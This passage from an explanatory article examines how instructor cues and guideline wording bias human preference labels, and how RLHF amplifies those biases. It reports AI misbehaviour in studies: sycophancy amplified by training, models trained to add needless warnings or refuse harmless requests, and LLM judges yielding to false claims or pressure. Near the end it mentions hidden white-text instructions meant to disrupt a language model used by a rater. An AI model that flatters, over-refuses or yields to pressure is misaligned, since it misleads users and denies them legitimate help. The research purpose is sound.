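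Cues that vary between instructors have an intermediate effect, because opposite leanings partly cancel. With 30 independent team leads whose leanings typically shift judgement by 0.13 SD, the reward model learns a typical advantage of about 0.04, in an unpredictable direction. With three leads, it is about 0.12. The leanings also cancel only if the teams label similar material. If one lead's team handles all the medical questions, the reward model can learn that lead's leaning on medical questions even though the average over the dataset looks balanced.

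One possible shared tendency of this kind, unrelated to instructors, is a systematic preference among raters for familiar wording. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on why trained models produce less varied text, attributes the loss of variety to this preference and reports finding it in existing datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the preference. A reward model that fits its raters more closely also reproduces their shared tendencies more closely.

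### What optimisation adds

Developers usually train the language model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving away from the model it started as. For a prompt *x*, training looks for the distribution of responses π that maximises

$$E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The starting model is π₀. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and λ is the penalty weight. A short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best distribution by setting the slope of this expression to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1:

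$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by *e* raised to the power of their score difference divided by the penalty weight λ. If cautious responses score 0.21 higher and λ is 0.1, the exponent is 2.1 and their odds rise about eightfold. If half of the starting model's responses were cautious, about 89% would be after training, all else equal.

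| Score advantage | Cautious share at penalty weight 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52.6% | 55% | 74% |
| 0.21 | 55.2% | 60% | 89% |
| 0.34 | 58.3% | 66% | 97% |

With a penalty weight of 1, a model that initially gives the cautious answer 50% of the time ends up giving it exactly as often as raters chose it. Any smaller weight exaggerates the raters' preference. The exaggeration comes from the objective itself, so a perfect optimiser would produce it too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the related point that a weak penalty tends to define a target in which a few kinds of response receive most of the probability.

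In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that training makes a trait more common when responses with the trait are over-represented among those with high scores. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model shows the trait. In the caution example, a starting share of 10% rises to about 47%. A response the model never gives can't become more common.

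They add a condition on the labels, because a trait can win most comparisons without having a higher average score if a few heavy defeats outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose the cautious answer wins 55.2% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 10% of the time on the tenth, where caution means refusing a harmless request. Its average score advantage is then slightly below zero, and light optimisation would make the model a little less cautious. Without the cue, the model would have lost more of its caution.

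Reward models can also select outputs without further training. In *best-of-N* selection, the language model writes *N* candidates and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. If scores on a prompt have an SD of 1, half of the candidates are cautious, and caution adds 0.21, the selected output is cautious about 59% of the time with 16 candidates and 62% with 64. This shift is much smaller than under the penalised objective at a weight of 0.1, because other differences between the candidates usually determine which one scores highest.

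Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction with publicly available reward models. For each prompt in which a user stated a mistaken belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses got the higher average score. Best-of-*N* selection made agreement more common on those prompts as *N* grew, and less common on the others. The experiment supports the claim that selection moves a model toward the kind of response with the higher average score, though it didn't involve instructor cues.

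### Where real training departs from the formula

The 89% figure is probably too high for most projects, mainly because "all else equal" rarely holds. On some prompts the best cautious answer is also clearer or more complete, and on others the bolder one is. If these other merits shift the score gap by an amount that varies across prompts with a mean of zero and an SD of 1, a penalty weight of 0.1 raises the cautious share across all prompts from 50% to only about 58%. The model still becomes strongly cautious on prompts where the other merits cancel out, but elsewhere they matter more than the cue.

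Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data for the reward model and exact optimisation. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and developers stop training before the language model reaches the theoretical optimum. The penalty weight may not stay fixed either, because developers often adjust it during training to hold the divergence near a target (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024). The language model can then change only by a limited amount, which is divided between caution and every other rewarded trait. The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score before training is equivalent to halving the penalty weight.

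Training could also make a language model more cautious than the calculation predicts, because the calculation treats an answer as either cautious or not. A language model can write answers more cautious than any the raters compared. If the reward model scores answers higher for each extra warning, training will push the language model to add more warnings, even though the same raters might have found three in a row ridiculous.

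Experiments with deliberately slanted labels suggest that a small number of them can shift a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every response containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. On test pairs that were identical except for a list, the model scored the list version higher 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, no more than about 500 pairs, the model scored the list version higher 77.5% of the time. Even 0.14% raised the figure to 71.5%.

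The small number of added labels had such a large effect partly because they were unanimous, the paired answers differed only in the list, and no other data contradicted them. In the caution example, the cue changes about 1,000 of 20,000 labels but leaves a 55–45 split, on pairs that differ in many other ways. That pattern would be harder for a reward model to isolate. Still, the list experiment shows that a reward model can pick up a slant that affects only a small share of the labels.

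Zhang and colleagues then trained language models with these reward models. In one test, a reward model chose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, and the language model learned from those pairs. The trained models used more lists and bold text than the starting model. This happened even with the reward model trained without slanted pairs, so slanted labels can't explain the whole increase. But adding pairs that favoured bold text produced a stronger preference for bold. Formatting increased more when the reward model kept scoring new responses during training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content. Adding a warning is likewise easier than giving a better explanation of a medical risk.

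### Wu's flipped labels

Wu, whose participants seldom objected to swapped answers, also measured how much label error a reward model can tolerate. He trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Before training, he swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of these pairs, but in none of the 8,552 test pairs.

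The average score margin between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one, in addition to the errors already in the dataset. The still larger reward models in commercial use might be even less sensitive to wrong labels, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model agrees with the recorded label, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped and by 4.5 points when 30% were. Yet the smaller model trained with 10% flipped labels picked a different winner than the clean model did on about 11% of the test pairs. Most of these changes offset each other in the accuracy figure, because some turned a correct prediction into a wrong one and others did the reverse.

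The location of the errors made a large difference. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the widest score margins or on those with the narrowest. Errors on the wide-margin pairs left most of the signal intact, while errors on the narrow-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. He argues that this is because reward models learn mostly from close calls. That explanation needs more support, since under the Bradley-Terry loss a label that contradicts a confident score produces the largest gradient. If the result holds up, it is a problem for labelling projects, because cues probably sway raters most on close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise describes label errors as concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts.

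Wu reversed labels without regard to caution, length or any other trait, so his experiment measures the effect of losing signal, whereas an instructor cue would shift labels in one direction. His targeted test also changed far more labels than any plausible cue would. It reversed every label on the closest 30% of pairs, while a 0.13 SD cue on the same pairs would change about 5% of their labels, or 1.6% of the whole dataset. Nothing in his results suggests that so few random errors would do noticeable harm. A cue of that size would do harm because the changed labels would all favor the same trait.

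Random errors also raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% flipped and 0.29 with 30% flipped. As the labels carried less information about quality, the reward model relied relatively more on length. Careless labelling could therefore strengthen a bias towards long answers from another source, such as a guideline's worked examples.

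For each of 200 prompts, Wu used each corrupted reward model to choose among up to 64 responses, and scored the choices with the model trained on clean labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased, and vanished at 50%. But the scores that each corrupted model assigned to its own selections kept rising as the number of candidates grew. A rising score during optimisation is therefore not evidence that the outputs are improving.

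### Why held-out labels miss the shift

Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. If the same raters labeled those comparisons under the same guideline, the test labels are exposed to the same cue as the training labels.

Suppose 60% of the test pairs have a fairly clear winner, and two reward models both predict 85% of those labels correctly. The other 40% are close calls between answers that differ in caution. Raters who have read the guideline choose the cautious answer in 55.2% of these. A reward model that has learned the cue predicts the cautious answer on every close call and scores 73.1% overall. A model that gives no weight to caution is right on half of the close calls and scores 71%. An engineer who removed the learned preference for caution would therefore see the score fall by two points and might conclude that the model had become worse.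 The two models would score the same on labels from raters who had never read the cue.

Checking the reward model's predicted probabilities against held-out data doesn't reveal the shift. The model predicts that raters will choose the cautious answer 55.2% of the time, and they do. The mistake is to treat those choices as what the client wants, or as what the raters would have preferred without the phrase.

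Wu could measure the damage in his experiment because he had the original labels. But a statistical comparison detected 10% corruption reliably only when he trained several models, and the simpler tests needed a reference model known to be clean. If a cue reaches every rater from the first day, the project has no clean labels for training a reference model. And if all the crowdworkers who labeled Wu's original dataset shared a bias, his clean model would have learned it too.

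Public benchmarks use labels from other people, but they can still miss a shift in the training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that scores on two such benchmarks barely changed when the training labels contained a systematic shift, and interprets this as a sign of robustness. The result may show robustness to the errors the experiment introduced, which the paper describes as calibration errors. But if most pairs in a benchmark have a clear winner, scores would also barely change when a cue about caution shifted the training labels, because an advantage of 0.21 reverses only narrow leads.

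*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) observes that preference labels don't record why a response won. Even a developer who notices that cautious answers score higher therefore can't tell from the labels alone that the guideline is the reason.

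## How to measure and reduce instructor influence in a labelling project

A developer who notices that cautious answers score higher can test whether the guideline is the reason by giving different raters different guidelines. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on task layout in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Some workers made both judgements on one screen, while others checked all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language. Depending on the version, workers marked between 51.6% and 59.0% of tweets as offensive and between 26.8% and 33.5% as hate speech. Models trained separately on the labels from each version also made different predictions.

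None of their versions hinted at a preferred answer. An experiment on instructor cues could keep this structure, vary the hint instead of the layout, and collect preference labels.

### Three guidelines, delivered in three ways

Suppose a client has no view on how cautious answers should be. It gives its raters guidelines that differ in only one sentence (invented here). The neutral version is "Good answers keep our users coming back." The other two versions replace "Good" with "Careful" or "Direct". A guideline writer could easily write any of these without meaning it as a rule. The opposite hints follow de Quidt and colleagues' bounding method, and comparing each with the neutral version shows whether one has more effect than the other.

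The client also varies how raters receive the guideline. A third of the raters in each group only read it. Another third also hear a recording of it being read aloud, and the rest join a video call in which a trainer reads it out and answers questions. This makes nine groups. For the recordings, the client can use a single take and replace only the sentence that differs. Live trainers can't repeat a reading exactly, and a trainer who presented all three versions would guess the purpose of the experiment. It is better to give each trainer one version and use many trainers, so that no single person's manner decides the result.

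These groups can't isolate an expectancy effect because the live trainers read the hint aloud. To test for one, the client could tell some trainers to expect careful answers to win and others to expect direct answers to win, then have them all give the neutral guideline to additional groups.

All groups judge the same pairs. Most should be close calls in which one answer is more cautious, and the client should use a pilot with other raters to choose them. The client should add a few pairs in which one answer contains an obvious error, to see whether a hint can override the specification, and a few in which both answers are equally cautious, where the hint should make no difference.

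To measure instructor influence, a project should give the same pairs to different raters under each set-up. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same raters instead labelled three different sets of pairs. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also had guidelines and background information, and for the third they could use search engines and language models as well. Labels from the first set raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points and labels from the second by 1.1 points. But the sets themselves could differ by up to 0.6 points, nearly as much as this 0.7-point gap, and raters may have carried habits from one set to the next.

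Pay must also be the same in every group. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports that clear rules and higher pay both improve performance, so a difference in either between groups could hide the effect of a hint or be mistaken for it. If the project uses gold questions, the right answers should be cautious as often as they are direct.

Random assignment takes care on a crowdsourcing platform. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers often post each condition as a separate task, so workers can choose the condition they prefer, and that the same workers may return for a second one. The client should therefore post a single task, randomly assign raters to groups after they accept it, and exclude anyone who has already taken part.

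After raters finish labelling, the client asks them which kind of answer they think it prefers, and pays a small bonus for correctly guessing what their guideline implied. If the hint in the guideline shifted the labels but not these guesses, it probably changed how raters saw the answers rather than what they believed about the client. Some raters should then keep judging new pairs for several weeks, to show whether the hint's effect fades or grows.

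### How many raters the experiment needs

Suppose the client wants an 80% chance of detecting a hint that moves the share of cautious choices from 50% to 55%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. At that risk level, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference will fall below the true difference half the time. For the observed difference to reach the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 standard errors from zero.

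A single yes-or-no label has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.2475 at 55%. With *n* independent labels in each group, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.4975/*n*. Setting 2.80 times this equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.4975}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

But labels from one rater are correlated. If each rater supplies 50 labels and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Multiplying 1,560 by 3.45 gives about 5,400 labels per group, or 108 raters. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption that a pilot should check. The client would need 47 raters per group if the correlation were 0.01, and 184 if it were 0.1.

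An analysis that ignores the correlation between ratings from the same participant can make weak evidence look very strong. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compares 60 participants who went through a step that drew on their own experience with 44 who didn't. Harm ratings averaged 3.12 in the first group and 2.78 in the second. The *p*-value for this difference is 0.029 when each participant counts as one observation, but below 0.0001 when each rating does.

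Asking each rater for more labels doesn't help much:

| Labels per rater | Labels per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,300 | 227 |
| 50 | 5,400 | 108 |
| 200 | 17,100 | 86 |

Even with unlimited labels from each rater, the client would need 78 raters per group. It can spread the 5,400 labels over 1,800 pairs, with three labels each. Using fewer pairs with more labels each would probably be less useful, since *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that adding items tends to reduce the variance more than adding ratings when a result depends on counting which side wins each item. The client should also mix the pairs across raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that the best number of raters per item for a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted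 for separate batches with separate sets of raters.

Nine groups of 108 make 972 raters and 48,600 labels, only slightly more than the 917 workers and 44,900 labels in Kern and colleagues' experiment. Typical evaluations are far smaller. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the most common design at a large language-technology conference in 2019 had three workers rate 100 items, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 or more on a 0-to-1 scale.

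Giving the two groups opposite hints makes the experiment more sensitive. If each hint moves the share by five points, the gap between the groups is ten points, and 27 raters per group would be enough to detect it. With 108 per group, the client can detect a gap of five points, or 2.5 points per hint. That is about the effect of one weakly worded sentence in the experiments of de Quidt and colleagues.

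Testing whether the gap between the hints is five points wider after live training than after reading takes twice as many raters per group as testing for a single gap of that size, because the client is comparing two gaps, each with its own error. Raters who share a trainer may also give similar labels, which increases the number needed. If each trainer has 12 raters, and the correlation between labels from different raters with the same trainer is just 0.005, the design effect rises from 3.45 to 6.2, and a live group needs about 194 raters and 16 trainers. An experiment with only one trainer per guideline couldn't separate the effect of the guideline from that of the trainer, however many raters it had.

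### Comparing the reward models

The client trains a reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same initial model. It can also pool the labels from the three forms of training, which gives 16,200 labels for each guideline. All the models then score the same new pairs of answers. In each pair, an editor has made one answer more cautious and changed as little else as possible. If the hints moved the share of labels favouring the cautious answer to 55% in one group and 45% in the other, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the cautious answer's score advantage will differ by about 0.4 between the two models.

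Noisier labels narrow the gaps between a reward model's scores, so the client should divide each gap by the model's typical gap on pairs where one answer contains an obvious error.

Kern and colleagues trained ten models on each set of labels with different random seeds, which shows how much the results depend on chance in training, but not how much they depend on which raters happened to be in each group. To estimate that, the client can shuffle the raters between the guideline groups and retrain the models many times. A hint has probably affected the reward model if the real gap is larger than nearly all the gaps from shuffled groups.

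Accuracy is a poor substitute for comparing scores, partly because held-out labels share any shift in the training labels. Kern and colleagues also found that models didn't perform better on labels from the version of the task they were trained on than on labels from other versions, so checking accuracy alone would have missed clear differences in the models' predictions.

### Scripts, recordings and blind instructors

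A client that can't run the full experiment can still reduce its instructors' influence. A script stops them from adding their own opinions, but they can still stress one word more than another, as Rosenthal's experimenters seem to have done. A recording lets people check the emphasis before any rater hears it, but every rater then hears the same emphasis. To avoid this, the client can have five people record the script and assign raters to the recordings at random. It can then compare the five groups' labels to see how much the voice affects them.

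Both remedies have a drawback, because raters often have questions that the script doesn't answer. The client can take questions in writing and send the same reply to everyone. This won't prevent a misleading reply, but it leaves a record of what raters read and when.

Researchers often keep experimenters blind to the hypothesis or to each participant's condition, as Gilder and Heerey did in their first experiment, so that the experimenters have no expectation to pass on. In a labelling project, blinding can only be partial, because trainers must know the specification to teach it. But they don't need to know which model the client hopes will win, which trait the client is worried about, or how the first week's labels turned out. Withholding those facts removes some expectations, but not a trainer's own preference for cautious answers, and it won't work for a team lead who reviews disputed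 items.

### Examples and guideline authors

Worked examples can mislead raters by chance alone. Suppose a guideline has three examples, and in each one the preferred answer is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter. The chance that it is longer in all three or shorter in all three is 25%. If answers differ in ten such traits, independently of one another, the chance that at least one trait predicts the preferred answer in all three examples is 94%. With eight examples, the chance that a trait predicts all eight falls to about 8%, although a trait that predicts seven of them may still mislead raters.

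The client can check its examples for length, lists, warnings and apologies, then replace some until responses with each trait are preferred about as often as they are rejected. This only works for traits that someone thought to check. The client can also draw a different set of examples for each rater from a large pool, so that accidental patterns vary between raters and partly cancel. A project that provides only one example can't balance traits in either way. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), raters got one labelled sample as a guide to format, and some may have taken it as a guide to content too.

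Several authors can also write separate guidelines from the same specification, with raters assigned to them at random. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), the share of tweets that people marked as offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across the five versions of the tweet task. If guidelines by different authors varied as much, averaging over four of them would reduce the typical error to about 1.7 points. But authors who work in the same office may share a taste, and averaging won't remove that. The client also has to check that the authors haven't written different rules, or it will mix two specifications in one dataset.

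### What the rater sees

Hiding which model wrote an answer is easy and common. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), raters compared "Response A" and "Response B" in random order. Hiding the names stops raters from favouring the client's new model because of its name. Raters may still recognise a model by its style, and hiding its name doesn't counter a hint that the client prefers cautious answers.

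The same project let raters declare a tie. A tie or "unsure" button should help with close calls, where a forced choice makes raters look for any reason to prefer one answer, including a guess about the client. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. But a rater whose impression has shifted won't feel unsure, and one who fears dismissal may avoid the button. The developer can count a tie as half a vote for each answer, since discarding ties would lose the evidence that raters found the answers equally good.

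*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a careful project that limited instructor cues during labelling but left room for them during rater screening. Its 16 raters saw two reports with neutral names in random order, and the full guidelines are public. Before starting, each rater had to match at least 80% of the researchers' answers on 20 practice pairs and pass a conversation with the lead annotator. Those steps may have taught raters useful standards or passed on the researchers' tastes.

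Publishing a guideline lets outsiders look for loaded wording and test it on their own raters, but it doesn't show them what the lead annotator said in conversations with raters. Ramírez and colleagues examined reports of 171 crowdsourcing experiments and produced a checklist for reporting such experiments, which covers instructions, pay, recruitment and quality control. Labelling projects could use much of it and add recordings of training calls and a dated list of changes to the guideline.

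### Four consistency checks

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on whether a rater has a real preference. The first three use the share of repeated judgements that match. On a 100-point scale, they suggest counting two ratings as a match if they are within, say, 15 points of each other. The fourth uses the correlation between a rater's judgements of related items.

| Check | Data the project needs | What a low score suggests |
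|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same rater judges the same item again in a later session | The rater has no view |
| Framing | The same rater judges equivalent items with different wording | The rater forms a view from the wording |
| Order | The same rater judges the same pair with the answers in the opposite order | The rater takes a shortcut, such as choosing the first acceptable answer |
| Cross-item | The same rater judges several items that involve the same value | The rater has no settled position on that value |

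Most preference datasets contain none of these repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small subset of repeated items would help, but they don't say how small it can be. A changed answer isn't always an error. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who identified attempts at social influence changed some labels between rounds while becoming faster and more confident. However, groups that changed fewer labels tended to show more signs of improving quality.

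Consistency checks can't detect a steady response to a cue, such as a preference for long answers that raters could pick up from worked examples. A small tilt shared by all raters is just as hard to detect. If raters choose at random, but a hint raises their chance of picking the cautious answer from 50% to 55%, they repeat their choice 50.5% of the time instead of 50%.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) illustrates the same limit for groups. People compared placements of advertisements in chatbot answers, with and without an advertising label. Random halves of the data agreed almost perfectly (reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it). Both figures could be just as high if the label had reversed most people's preferences, which only a comparison between the two conditions could reveal.

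Repeated labels do help in analysing noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a label into parts due to the item, the rater and the circumstances of the moment. If every rater received the same hint, this kind of analysis would probably attribute its effect to the items.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving more weight in training to raters with higher consistency scores, but this could increase the influence of a hint. Suppose half the raters choose at random in close calls, and the other half always pick the cautious answer because of a hint. With equal weights, cautious answers get 75% of the votes. If the client weights raters by how often they repeat a choice, the raters who follow the hint count twice as much as those who choose at random, and the share rises to 83%.

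### Replacing raters with language models

Replacing human labellers with language models may not eliminate instructor influence, even though a model has no wages to protect and never meets a trainer. Wu tested fifteen models as judges of 200 pairs of chatbot answers. After each model had chosen an answer, he calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked it to explain why. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

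Most models did much better than Wu's human participants, who accepted 91% of swaps. But the models had an easier task, because the conversation still contained both answers and their own earlier reasoning, while people saw only the swapped answer. When Wu had the models give their first choice without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

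In another condition, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but told it, without giving reasons, that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. A coding error had mixed the two conditions for the other two models. Evidently, a model that notices a false statement about its choice may still abandon that choice under pressure. Wu didn't put people under the same pressure, so the experiment can't show whether they would give way less often.

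Wu applied this pressure after the model had chosen, but an automated judge normally answers once, unchallenged. A hint in the judge's instructions is a more realistic risk, which Wu didn't test. The judge would then read the same hint before every label, with no inattentive or stubborn raters to weaken its effect. He also tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Reiter and colleagues have since tested seven models, including the newer GPT-5.4, on the tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment. When they repeated a task in the same form, the chance-corrected agreement between a model's labels was 0.91. When they changed features such as question order or the number of tweets shown at once, agreement fell to 0.76. Across versions, the share of tweets marked as offensive varied 1.4 times as much for models as for people, and the share marked as hate speech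 varied 1.9 times as much, although people and models had seen different versions. Reiter and colleagues kept the wording the same throughout, so changing it could add to this variation.

The choice of model also affects the labels. On identical tweets, GPT-5.4 marked 18.6% as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini marked 39.8%. Labels from a single model are in this respect like labels from a single rater, and collecting more of them won't reveal how unusual that model's judgments are.

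Language models make the experiment with three guidelines much cheaper. A model that starts each task afresh can judge the same pair under all three without memory or practice affecting its answers, so a client can screen its guideline for loaded sentences in an afternoon. The results won't necessarily carry over to people. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people marked as offensive by about six percentage points, but raised the share that models marked as offensive by nearly three.

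Some clients may be using language models as raters without knowing it. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the researchers caught a rater using one during a pilot. They then added instructions in white text, invisible to human readers, that would interfere with the answer if a rater pasted the task into a language model.
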